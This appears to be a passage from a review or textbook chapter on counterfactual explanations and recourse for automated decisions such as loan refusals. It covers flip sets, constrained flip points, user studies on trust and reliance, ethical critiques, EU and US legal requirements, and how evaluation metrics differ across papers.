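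An applicant can also use a flip set to find errors in the lender's data. If an item requires a clean repayment record and the applicant has never missed a payment, they should get the record corrected instead of changing their behaviour. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this an appeal. They suggest that every flip set come with two instructions: contact a named authority if the listed values already describe you, and otherwise make the changes by a given date.

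### Reports that also list what would not help

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, produce a fuller explanation for neural networks. They use constrained flip points, which are the closest points on the decision boundary that can be reached by changing only a chosen set of features $S$:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \hat{x}_j = x_j \ \text{ for every } j \notin S$$

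With one numerical feature, the computer searches a range of values. If the output flips somewhere between debts of $0 and $10,000, the computer tries $5,000, keeps the half that contains the flip, and repeats. With a categorical feature, it tries each category.

To write an explanation report, the computer first finds the closest flip point with every feature free to change. It then repeats the search for each feature alone, for groups of features measured on the same scale, and for any other combination of interest. The report lists changes that would leave the output as it is, changes that would flip it, and the smallest change that would do so. An ordinary flip set leaves out the changes that would not help, although listing them could save an applicant a lot of wasted effort.

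One report examines a person in a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, which has 10,459 records labelled as good or bad risks. A network that used 20 features and was 72.9% accurate on test data rated this person a bad risk. No change to any single feature could flip the rating, but changing two features together could flip it for 29 of the 190 possible pairs. Changing all the features about past delinquencies was not enough, and neither was changing all those about how much of their credit the person was using. The person therefore has no single thing to fix, but it would be wrong to conclude that no feature mattered.

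The smallest change in this report altered five features, including the average age of the person's accounts (from 84 to 111.2 months) and the number of satisfactory accounts (from 20 to 24). But the report also lists two changes that would together be enough without any others: an average age above 96 months and more than 20 satisfactory accounts. As printed, these results can't both be right, because the five-feature change goes further on both features and also changes three others. Either the pair is not always sufficient, or the search missed a smaller change. The five-feature change also moves the most recent delinquency from two months ago to zero months ago, which, taken literally, means that a more recent missed payment would help.

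### A bill of minus $2.3 million

The second report uses the same records of 30,000 credit card customers as Ustun and colleagues' first experiment. Here the network was 81.8% accurate on test data, slightly better than the 80.6% reported earlier for logistic regression. The report is for a 24-year-old woman with a credit limit of $20,000 and a current bill of $3,913, whom the network expected to default. Any one of four changes would have flipped the prediction:

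- a credit limit of $118,040
- a payment of $24,750 two months ago, instead of $689
- an education level of "other", instead of university
- a current bill of −$2,310,000

A negative bill means the bank owes the customer money. Someone who owes nothing cannot default on the next payment, so a bill of zero should have been enough to change the prediction. But the network would have kept predicting default until the bank owed her more than $2.3 million.

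Test accuracy did not reveal this fault because it only measures how often the network is right about customers like those in the data. According to Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, the training data had no examples from which the network could learn what a zero bill means for someone like her. The search for a flip point led to a region with no customers in it, where the network's answer was plainly wrong. This shows that nobody should use this network to advise her about her bill, but not that the network was wrong about the woman herself, who may well have defaulted.

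A flip set for the same woman would probably have hidden the problem. A sensible action set would not allow negative bills or changes to past payments, so the strangest items would disappear and the rest would look more reasonable. An auditor looking for faults may therefore learn more from a search without those limits.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also created a fault on purpose. In the original network, age had less influence on flips than any other feature. They removed 70% of the customers under 35 from the training data and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, to 80.83%, but age became the third most influential feature. To repair this, they added flip points to the training data. If a customer had defaulted and their closest flip point was older, they added that point with the label "default". If a customer had not defaulted and their closest flip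 point was younger, they added it with the label "no default". After they retrained the network again, age dropped to eleventh place and accuracy was 80.9%.

Constrained flip points can also reveal a dependence that is easy to miss in a confidence score. A network trained on US census records gave a 25-year-old Black man a 99.89% probability of earning $50,000 or less. Changing his race altered this by at most 0.07 percentage points, which looks negligible, though it could have raised his probability of a higher income from 0.11% to 0.18%. The researchers then held his education at 11th grade and looked for the closest flip point. As a Black man, he would have had to change occupation and marital status, be 41.9 years old and work 44.3 hours a week. With his race changed to Asian, he would have needed the same changes in occupation and marital status, but at 32.4 years old and 42.4 hours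 a week. These results cover one man and one network, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they are a good reason to investigate.

### Reading a flip as a cause

Most models learn which features correlate with an outcome, but not which ones cause it. People with high salaries are more likely to rent penthouses, but renting a penthouse does not raise anyone's salary. A counterfactual such as "if you had rented a penthouse, the model would have predicted a high salary" is true of the model, but it sounds like a claim about what causes high salaries.

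Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another heard that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third heard this and also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

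Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and then how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the counterfactuals did not significantly change the first rating but significantly increased the second. People who saw them were more willing to tell Tom to buy an office plant, even though they did not see the plant as a better sign of a high salary. Recommendations for an advanced degree and the choice of sector were already high and did not differ significantly between the groups.

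The effect was small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found it again. Half of them also read a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. With the note, their recommendations were no longer significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

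The researchers treat willingness to recommend an action as a measure of causal belief, which is reasonable here because the question mentioned the hope of raising Tom's salary. But the AI system was fictional, and changing any one factor could flip its prediction, which made the counterfactuals unusually simple. The note also lowered recommendations for almost all factors, so it may make people generally more cautious without helping them separate good advice from bad. A lender could still add a similar note to a flip set at almost no cost.

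### Are counterfactuals the best advice?

An applicant who only wants the loan can ignore causes and focus on what would flip the decision. Even for this purpose, a counterfactual may not be the most useful thing to receive. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared counterfactuals with alternatives in three experiments, which analysed data from 100, 100 and 102 participants.

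Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a logistic regression model decided who was accepted. Participants could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. They had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. They earned a bonus only if their plan succeeded, and the bonus was larger for faster plans.

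The model had no information about the timetable. In some tasks, the courses in the explanation fitted into two semesters. In others they took three, although a different successful plan would have taken two. Real applicants often face the same kind of problem, because they have constraints that no lender has on file.

In the first experiment, participants saw either one counterfactual or reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart that also showed how important each skill was. The third compared reason codes with two counterfactuals side by side.

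| Experiment and explanation | Students accepted | Semesters, advice fits timetable | Semesters, advice doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | **2.00** | 2.90 |
| 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | **2.47** |
| 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2: reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | **2.52** |
| 3: two counterfactuals | **88.1%** | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | **2.36** |

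(Bold marks a statistically significant advantage. The semester figures count successful plans only.)

A single counterfactual did not get more students accepted than reason codes, which listed skills in order of importance. When the counterfactual's advice didn't fit the timetable, about nine in ten successful plans took the full three semesters, compared with about half for reason codes. Most participants copied the counterfactual closely. With reason codes, they were more likely to mention time and to switch to the second most important skill when courses in the most important one started too late.

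Showing participants two counterfactuals instead of reason codes raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points. Participants also made faster plans when one of the two counterfactuals fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34). When neither did, nearly everyone who succeeded took three semesters. One participant concluded that the student would risk eviction whatever they chose, although a faster plan existed. This mistake is easy to make with any flip set that doesn't list every option.

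About three-quarters of participants preferred the counterfactuals to reason codes and said they liked having exact numbers. A lender that chose explanations based on customers' preferences would therefore choose the kind that led to slower plans whenever the advice didn't fit.

Because the experiment was designed so that the counterfactuals would sometimes be unhelpful, it can't show how often this happens in real life. The data were artificial, and the participants were not the people who had been refused. The results also apply to one or two counterfactuals, not a complete list. Each task had seven successful combinations of courses, and someone who could see all seven would have found the fast one. Upadhyay and colleagues limited the number of counterfactuals shown because institutions are unlikely to reveal enough for people to reconstruct their models. None of the experiments gave participants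 both reason codes and counterfactuals, which seems the obvious next step.

### Is recourse the right ethical standard?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is a basic requirement for a good life in a society where algorithms and bureaucracies make important decisions. People pursue distant goals through smaller steps. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so being refused the loan threatens the whole plan. Such planning only makes sense if people can expect to find a way around setbacks, so they need to know what would reverse a refusal.

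The argument relies on an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Some goods are valuable because they benefit us across many possible situations, including ones that never arise. A friend, for example, is someone who would also help you if things went badly. In the same way, a person who has recourse can get a bad decision reversed now and can count on being able to do so in future. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer a second argument for readers who base ethics on dignity. If dignity depends on being able to choose one's goals and direct one's life, people need to understand what stands in their way.

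This is a much broader idea of recourse than the ability to flip a fixed model's decision, and a flip set often doesn't provide it. The person may be unable to make all the changes together, and the model may change before they reapply. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also point out that an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open the savings and retirement accounts listed in a flip set. Advice from different institutions can also conflict. Research universities may tell an academic job seeker to publish more, while small colleges may tell them to stop publishing and teach more.

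They also worry about advice that is possible to follow but too demanding, such as risky eye surgery for a would-be pilot. Giving someone this advice suggests that they have only themselves to blame if they don't follow it. They propose, among other things, that panels of experts and affected people, rather than programmers, decide which changes count as actionable.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh go further and reject the view that actionable explanations are ethically preferable. They argue that recourse moves responsibility from the institution to the individual. In their analogy, a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. It would be absurd to explain this to the tenants by saying that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture along the walls and installed several fountains, even if this were true and they could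 act on it in their next flat. It would also distract them from their claim against the landlord. Similarly, the 65-year-old who hears only about debt and income may never learn of grounds to challenge the bank's use of age.

Their second objection is that recourse advice contains hidden assumptions. "Cut non-essential spending" requires someone to judge what is essential, and an applicant may not agree that donations to their church are optional. Advice to change careers leaves out discrimination and the cost of retraining.

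The third objection, explanation hacking, gives the chapter its title. A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, and whoever selects among them can choose those that suit their purposes. A lender could give every applicant a true counterfactual and still hide its model's bias. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They recommend that developers register their selection method in advance and keep to it, even when the resulting explanation is unwelcome.

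They propose instead that explanations should aim first at understanding, by identifying the core reasons for a decision. They consider three replies. The first is that any counterfactual gives people some understanding of the model. They accept this, but answer that a minor fact about the model is not the understanding people want. The second is that several counterfactuals can be true at once, so none of them is "the" reason. They respond that some reasons still matter more than others. The third is that people want advice they can use. They don't object to giving it, as long as an explanation of the core reasons always comes with it. They would call the advice a recommendation rather than an explanation, following *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022).

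This last reply removes much of the disagreement. The reason lets the 65-year-old challenge the rule about age, and the flip shows them how to get the loan under that rule. They may want to do either, so a lender that gives only one withholds something useful. The Upadhyay experiments add a practical argument for reasons, since a simple ranking helped people plan around problems that the model did not account for.

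The proposal's weak point is finding the core reasons, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they have no method for it. In the example at the start of this section, age explained everything or nothing depending on the comparison. A lender could therefore hack a list of reasons too, by choosing a convenient comparison. Registering the method in advance would help with both kinds of explanation.

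### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reason for the refusal in an adverse action notice. A flip set does not give that reason, so it cannot replace the notice. For the 65-year-old, a notice with only the advice about debt and income would leave out the one fact that made the difference.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The 2025 case at the Court of Justice of the European Union began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data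 equal weight, and an Austrian court decided that this was not enough.

The Court of Justice held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested giving people counterfactual information, which can also include features that a person cannot act on. An expert in the Austrian proceedings gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the company should disclose. Only the address could appear in a flip set, so a flip set alone might leave out most of what CK was entitled to know. When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the regulation also gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision, and contesting it is difficult without knowing the reasons for it.

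A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that its model is a trade secret. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

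## Do people who see counterfactual explanations judge outputs better?

A right to contest automated decisions is most useful to people who can tell which decisions are likely to be wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on whether counterfactual explanations help with this, but most measured how much people trusted the model, how well they understood it (usually by asking them to predict its behaviour), or how often they followed its advice. These are easier to measure, but high scores don't show that anyone's confidence is warranted, because people can trust, understand and follow a model that is often wrong.

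The standard that matters here comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*: people should follow correct advice and turn down incorrect advice. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. There are only two options, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right decision. An explanation could change the officer's decisions in several ways:

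| | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| More trust in every output | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Less trust in every output | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| Better judgement | 72 | 4 | 88 |

If the officer trusts every output more, they make six more correct decisions but also follow 90% of the wrong outputs instead of 60%. Their accuracy improves only because the model is usually right. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people are judging outputs better, and researchers need to look at right and wrong outputs separately.

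### Explaining the confidence score

A flip set explains how to change a decision, but someone who is deciding whether to believe it may want to know why the model's confidence score is high or low. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, search for changes that move the confidence score past a chosen value $T$ but leave the predicted class as it is:

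$$\min_{x'}\ \|x - x'\|_{1,w} + |U(x') - T|$$

Here $x$ is the person's data and $x'$ is the altered version. The first term adds up the changes to the features, weighted as Wachter and colleagues suggested. The second term keeps the new score, $U(x')$, close to $T$. In the search, the new score must also be on the opposite side of $T$ from the old one, while the altered data must stay on the same side of the decision boundary.

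The confidence score here is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, a probability of $P$ for the predicted class gives a score of $2P - 1$. The applicant in the earlier loan example earns $50,000 and scores −2.5. With logistic regression, the probability of refusal is 92.4%, so the confidence score is 84.8%. If $T$ is 50%, one way to bring the confidence score below it is to raise the applicant's income to $80,000. The probability of refusal then falls to 73.1% and the confidence score to 46.2%, but the lender still refuses.

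In an example from the paper, the model predicts that a 63-year-old who works 12 hours a week in a service job earns less than $50,000, with a score of 57.8%. The prediction would stay the same if this person had a skilled specialist job or were a manager, but the score would fall to 42.1% or 30.1%, respectively. At a score of 30.1%, the model still gives the predicted class a probability of 65%, but it is easy to mistake the score for a sign that the prediction is probably wrong.

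Le and colleagues tested these explanations on 180 crowd workers in the United States. Half worked with predictions of income from census data, and half with predictions of whether employees would leave their company. Both models were logistic regressions with seven features. For each task, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw tables of counterfactual examples, and 30 saw graphs of how the confidence score changes as one feature varies.

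Participants answered ten questions each. Each question described three people for whom the model made the same prediction, and asked which prediction had the highest confidence score. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Participants then rated their trust in the model on a 10-point scale.

In both tasks, people who saw either type of explanation answered the questions better and reported more trust than people who saw none. The effects were medium to large by the usual conventions ($r$ above 0.41, $p$ below 0.005). How well people answered did not differ significantly between tables and graphs. People reported more trust with graphs than with tables in the income task ($r$ = 0.26), but the difference was not significant in the staff task.

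The result on understanding is weaker than it looks because participants without explanations saw each person's features and predicted class but no confidence scores, while the explanations contained several. In a logistic regression, a change of occupation that lowers the score for one person also lowers it for others with the same prediction, as long as their prediction doesn't flip. Participants could therefore often find the answer in the explanation. Without one, it made sense not to answer, since guessing among three options loses a point per question on average. The experiment shows that people could use the explanations, but it can't separate the benefit of counterfactuals from the benefit of seeing any confidence scores at all.

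The participants' written reasons also show a weakness of short lists of examples. Many people who saw the tables looked for the closest example instead of a trend. One question listed three employees with daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. Lower pay meant a higher score for leaving, but a participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, a value in the explanation. Graphs made trends easier to see, though many people were unwilling to extend them past the ends of the graph.

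The result on trust does not show that participants' trust was better placed, because Le and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy or ask participants to judge whether its predictions were right. Higher trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it, so a rise in average trust from 6 to 7 out of 10 would be a mistake for a model that deserves 5. Le and colleagues leave the question of whether such explanations improve decisions to future work.

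### Wrong advice about stroke patients

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) looked at right and wrong outputs separately. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a wrist to the mouth, as if drinking, and assessed the quality of the movement. They did this both alone and with help from a neural network, whose output came with one of two explanations. One was a chart of the three features that mattered most to the output, such as the range of elbow movement. The other added sentences about how features would have to change to flip the output. Every participant used both explanations.

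When the network was right, both explanations helped people make better assessments. When it was wrong, people did worse with its help than they had done alone, but counterfactuals reduced the damage:

| Fall in performance when the network was wrong | Feature chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

(The figures are points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms.)

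Overall, Lee and Chew report that over-reliance on wrong outputs was 21% lower with counterfactuals than with the charts. They had expected this because thinking about how to change an output should make people examine it more critically.

Participants reported much less trust with counterfactuals than with the charts, at 45 out of 100 compared with 74. But the network was right in only three of the experiment's eight cases, so the lower trust was more appropriate. Judging the explanations by reported trust alone would have favored the charts, which led people to accept more of the network's mistakes.

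This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 17 people and eight cases. The network did much better in earlier tests, with F1 scores of 93 and 79 for the two aspects of movement it assessed, so a trust score of 45 might be too low in normal use. The better assessments when the network was right suggest that counterfactuals did not simply make people sceptical of everything, but only three cases support this. The study compared counterfactuals only with another explanation, so it can't show whether they are better than the output alone.

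### A good model and a bad one

A larger experiment varied the quality of the model. In *AI Trust*, De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) recruited 215 people for an online game about wild mushrooms and analysed data from 211 of them. Players saw a mushroom's features, such as its smell and cap colour, and an AI's recommendation, then decided whether to eat the mushroom. After each of 12 decisions, they found out whether they had chosen well. Everyone played twice, once with a model that was 96% accurate and once with one that was 60% accurate because the researchers had reversed 30% of the labels in its data.

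One group saw no explanation. Another saw counterfactuals generated by DiCE, and a third saw feature importance, which shows how much each feature contributed to the recommendation. This is how often each group followed the AI:

| Explanation | 96% accurate model | 60% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactuals | 84% | 81% |
| Feature importance | 93% | 75% |

People who saw feature importance followed the good model more and the bad model less than the other groups did. People who saw counterfactuals did not differ significantly from people who saw no explanation.

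Reported trust, on a scale from 0 to 7, averaged 5.3 for the good model and 4.1 for the bad one, so people had noticed the difference. Yet without an explanation they followed both models equally often. Feature importance raised reported trust in both models, and de Brito Duarte and colleagues warn that explanations may therefore lead people to over-rely on poor systems. But in their data, the people who saw feature importance were the least likely to follow the bad model.

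Even these figures don't show whether the recommendations people rejected were the wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 60 of them right, and someone follows 75. At best, they follow all 60 right ones and reject 25 wrong ones, making 85 correct decisions. At worst, they follow all 40 wrong ones and reject 25 right ones, making 35. So a person who follows a bad model less often has learned something about the model, but may not have learned which of its outputs to doubt.

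Cau (2025) reports more encouraging results for counterfactuals in a loan experiment. People found them harder to understand, but made more accurate decisions with them and relied on the AI more when it was correct. A high confidence score from the AI also made people rely on it more.

### Ranges instead of single values

Counterfactuals in these experiments usually gave one exact value for each change. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared single values with ranges. For one refused loan application, the single-point explanation listed an applicant income of $854, while the range explanation listed $412 to $1,013. The method they used guarantees that the model will approve any application whose features all fall within the stated ranges.

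In their experiment, 252 people answered 12 questions about a loan model. Some questions asked which change was most likely to get an application approved. Others asked whether the model would approve a new application, and the rest asked which small change to an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal. User confidence was how often people chose "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely" when predicting the model's decisions on new applications.

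| Average score | Single points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| "Very likely" answers (of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Ranges made people more confident and more often correct than single points did. People shown ranges often checked whether an application's values fell inside them. People shown single points often judged by how close an application was to the suggested values, which is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Showing the same information as numbers, sentences or diagrams made no significant difference to understanding, though people answered about two minutes faster with diagrams than with sentences.

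VanNostrand and colleagues also found that more confident people tended to answer more questions correctly. Some of this link could come from the type of explanation people saw, since those who saw ranges scored higher on both confidence and accuracy. People were also confident about what the model would do next, not about whether it had been right to refuse. An applicant can be justifiably sure that a model will approve an income of $900 without knowing whether its first decision was fair or accurate.

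*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, a 2026 study by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, added a group without explanations. It asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. The other groups saw feature importance, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate, and an explanation if their group received one, before making their own estimate. Only people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people without an explanation. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, although the paper calls ranges clearly superior. Compared with no explanation, errors on the study's standardised scale were 0.16 lower with ranges and 0.12 lower with single points, so the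 advantage of ranges over single points may be small or absent.

For the next 20 houses, participants saw only the features and had to guess both the true price and the model's estimate. None of the explanations helped with either guess. VanNostrand and colleagues found a large effect, but their participants could look at an explanation while they answered, whereas Röber's had to apply what they remembered from earlier houses to new ones. Ranges seem to help people answer questions about the case they are looking at, but may not help them learn how the model works.

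In the last part, participants saw the features of 30 houses and chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own before seeing the model's estimate. People who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation, but only when all of a house's features were visible. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, most people in every group chose the model.

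Choosing the model more often was probably sensible, since people generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgement. But that choice doesn't show that people could recognise a bad estimate, because they hadn't seen the estimates when they chose. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

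### More control and more warnings

Letting people decide which counterfactuals they see might also help them. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with 64 students. The students spent 30 minutes exploring a model with features labelled only A to E, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about loans or salaries. They could request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group could make features more or less likely to change, or exclude them altogether. The computer varied these settings at random for another group and kept them fixed for a third.

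| Average score | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested (of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Understanding, self-rated (of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with control explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, but felt that they understood the model less. Tested understanding was similar in all three groups, so people's sense of how well they understood the model was a poor guide to their actual understanding. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people with fixed settings may have had an illusion of understanding. It's also possible that people with control became more aware of what they didn't know. With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from control.

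A company could warn people in advance about what its model gets wrong instead of explaining each output better. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, an experiment with 418 people in the United Kingdom. They preregistered it, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. Participants judged 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was a melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

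Before the task, one group of participants saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or a mix of the two. A fifth group saw the mix and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. This was a general warning about stability, whereas a counterfactual gives information about the stability of one output.

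The warning had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers compared people's trust in the predictions with six measures of the model's performance, and people who had seen the warning differed significantly from people who had seen no examples on three of the six comparisons. For people's estimates of the model's accuracy, the difference was significant on four of six. The warning had no significant effect on scores from a standard questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trust AI in general.

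The set of 15 predictions that a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in the predictions and the model's performance, while the information given beforehand added about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but 31% overstates how much they noticed. Suppose one set is 60% accurate and another is 90% accurate, and everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. People who see the first set are then 10 points too trusting, and people who see the second are 20 points too distrustful. The set explains all of the variation in the gap, even though nobody has noticed how accurate the predictions are. In the study, the set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

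Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because the participants never found out which predictions were correct. In the mushroom game, people learned the right answer after every decision and reported less trust in the worse model.

### Why the results differ

Some of the conflicts come from differences in what researchers measured and what they compared counterfactuals with. Counterfactuals raised reported trust in Le's experiment, lowered it in Lee and Chew's, and made no significant difference in the mushroom game. But Le's experiment compared them with no explanation, while Lee and Chew's compared them with charts that people trusted a great deal, so the same explanation could produce both results.

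In experiments on software agents that learn by trial and error, how much counterfactuals helped people depended on which explanations they were compared with. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people identified a flawed game-playing agent far more often when a neural network generated the counterfactuals than when they came from real moments in past games. The real moments were often too different from the situation in question. *ACTER* (2024) compared counterfactuals with explanations that people could not act on. Participants rated the counterfactuals as more useful, but were no better at finding and correcting failures with them.

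The model's error rate also affects which explanations look helpful. Suppose that, in a task with two options, an explanation makes people reject 10 more of every 100 outputs at random. If only 37.5% of the outputs are right, as in Lee and Chew's experiment, people make 2.5 more correct decisions on average. If 96% are right, as with the better mushroom model, they make 9.2 fewer. An explanation that only creates doubt can therefore look helpful in an experiment with many wrong outputs and do harm in ordinary use.

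People also need some way to check an output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this with an AI that proposed routes through mazes. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation highlighted where a route went through a wall. The stroke videos also gave people something to check the output against, which may be why counterfactuals helped there. A loan officer who learns that $2,250 less debt would flip a refusal has no comparable way to check whether the applicant would have defaulted.

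Expertise may help for the same reason. In Lee and Chew's experiment, counterfactuals removed about two-thirds of the harm that wrong outputs did to therapists' assessments, but less than a quarter of the harm to laypeople's. Yet compared with the charts, counterfactuals improved how often laypeople rejected wrong outputs by 35%, against 19% for therapists. One possible reason for the difference is that people can reject a wrong assessment without knowing the correct one. In *Show Me How* (2025), a study of counterfactuals with help from a chatbot, novices also seemed inclined to rely on the chatbot too much, while better-informed users were more cautious, though the study did not measure over-reliance directly.

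In the mushroom game, feature importance helped ordinary players and counterfactuals did not, so expertise can't explain everything. De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that feature importance also showed people how uncertain a recommendation was. A counterfactual shows one way to get a different answer, but without a confidence score, people have to guess what the size of the change means.

The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that gave people reasons against its own answer only when they reported high trust. This reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in almost all settings. A flip set is not an argument against the model's answer, but a lender could use the same approach, for example by showing a loan officer, just before they accept the output, how small a change to the inputs would flip it.

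### Would a flip set help?

None of these experiments gave people a flip set and tested whether they could tell right outputs from wrong ones, and perhaps no experiment has. VanNostrand's participants saw explanations of loan decisions, but they predicted the model's behaviour instead of judging whether it was right. Kölmel's participants saw ten counterfactuals at a time, a format close to a flip set, but the features had no meaning and nobody could act on them. The career-counselling experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether people could make good plans rather than whether they could spot bad decisions.

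A flip set could even mislead people about which outputs to trust. A loan officer might assume that a refusal was borderline if an easy change would reverse it, and clearly right if its flip set is empty. In the earlier example, the officer would doubt Ben's refusal because a document could reverse it, and would accept Ana's, even though hers is more likely to be a mistake if the model is calibrated.

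To test this, researchers would need a realistic mix of right and wrong outputs. They would also need to compare people who saw a flip set with people who saw only the output, and with people who saw the output and its confidence score. The comparison with confidence scores matters because the scores are easier to produce and, as Cau found, already affect how much people rely on a model. With loans, the hardest part would be finding refusals known to be wrong, since refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Researchers could instead run a new model on past customers whose loans have ended, to see which of them it would have refused.

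## Why can results not be compared directly across models and datasets?

Published results are a poor guide to which method for generating flip sets is best. One paper might report that its flip sets require an average change of 0.2 for a neural network trained on census data, and another might report 0.4 for a linear model of loan defaults. The second method could still be better, because these figures depend on how the researchers scaled the features, which people they averaged over and what they allowed those people to change.

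### What the usual measures count

Suppose a model refuses $n$ people. A method proposes changes to $m$ of them, and $v$ of these proposals flip the output as intended. Two measures describe how often the method helps:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{v}{m}$$

If a method makes proposals to 50 of 100 people and all the proposals work, its coverage is 50% and its validity, as Verma and colleagues define it, is 100%. *RecourseBench*, a benchmark of 27 methods (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), divides the number of working proposals by all 100 people, so it would give the same method a validity of 50%.

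Three more measures describe the change itself. Let $x$ be the person's data, $x'$ the counterfactual, and $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ the training records closest to $x'$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{proximity} &= \sum_j |x_j - x'_j| \quad\text{or}\quad \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)^2}\\
\text{sparsity} &= \text{the number of features } j \text{ with } x_j \neq x'_j\\
\text{plausibility} &= \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|x' - z_i\|
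\end{aligned}$$

Lower values are better for all three, although the names suggest the opposite.

The two versions of proximity can give opposite rankings. If one counterfactual changes a single feature by 0.5 and another changes 16 features by 0.1 each, the first formula gives 0.5 and 1.6, so the single change is much smaller. The second formula, straight-line distance, gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the 16 changes together are slightly smaller.

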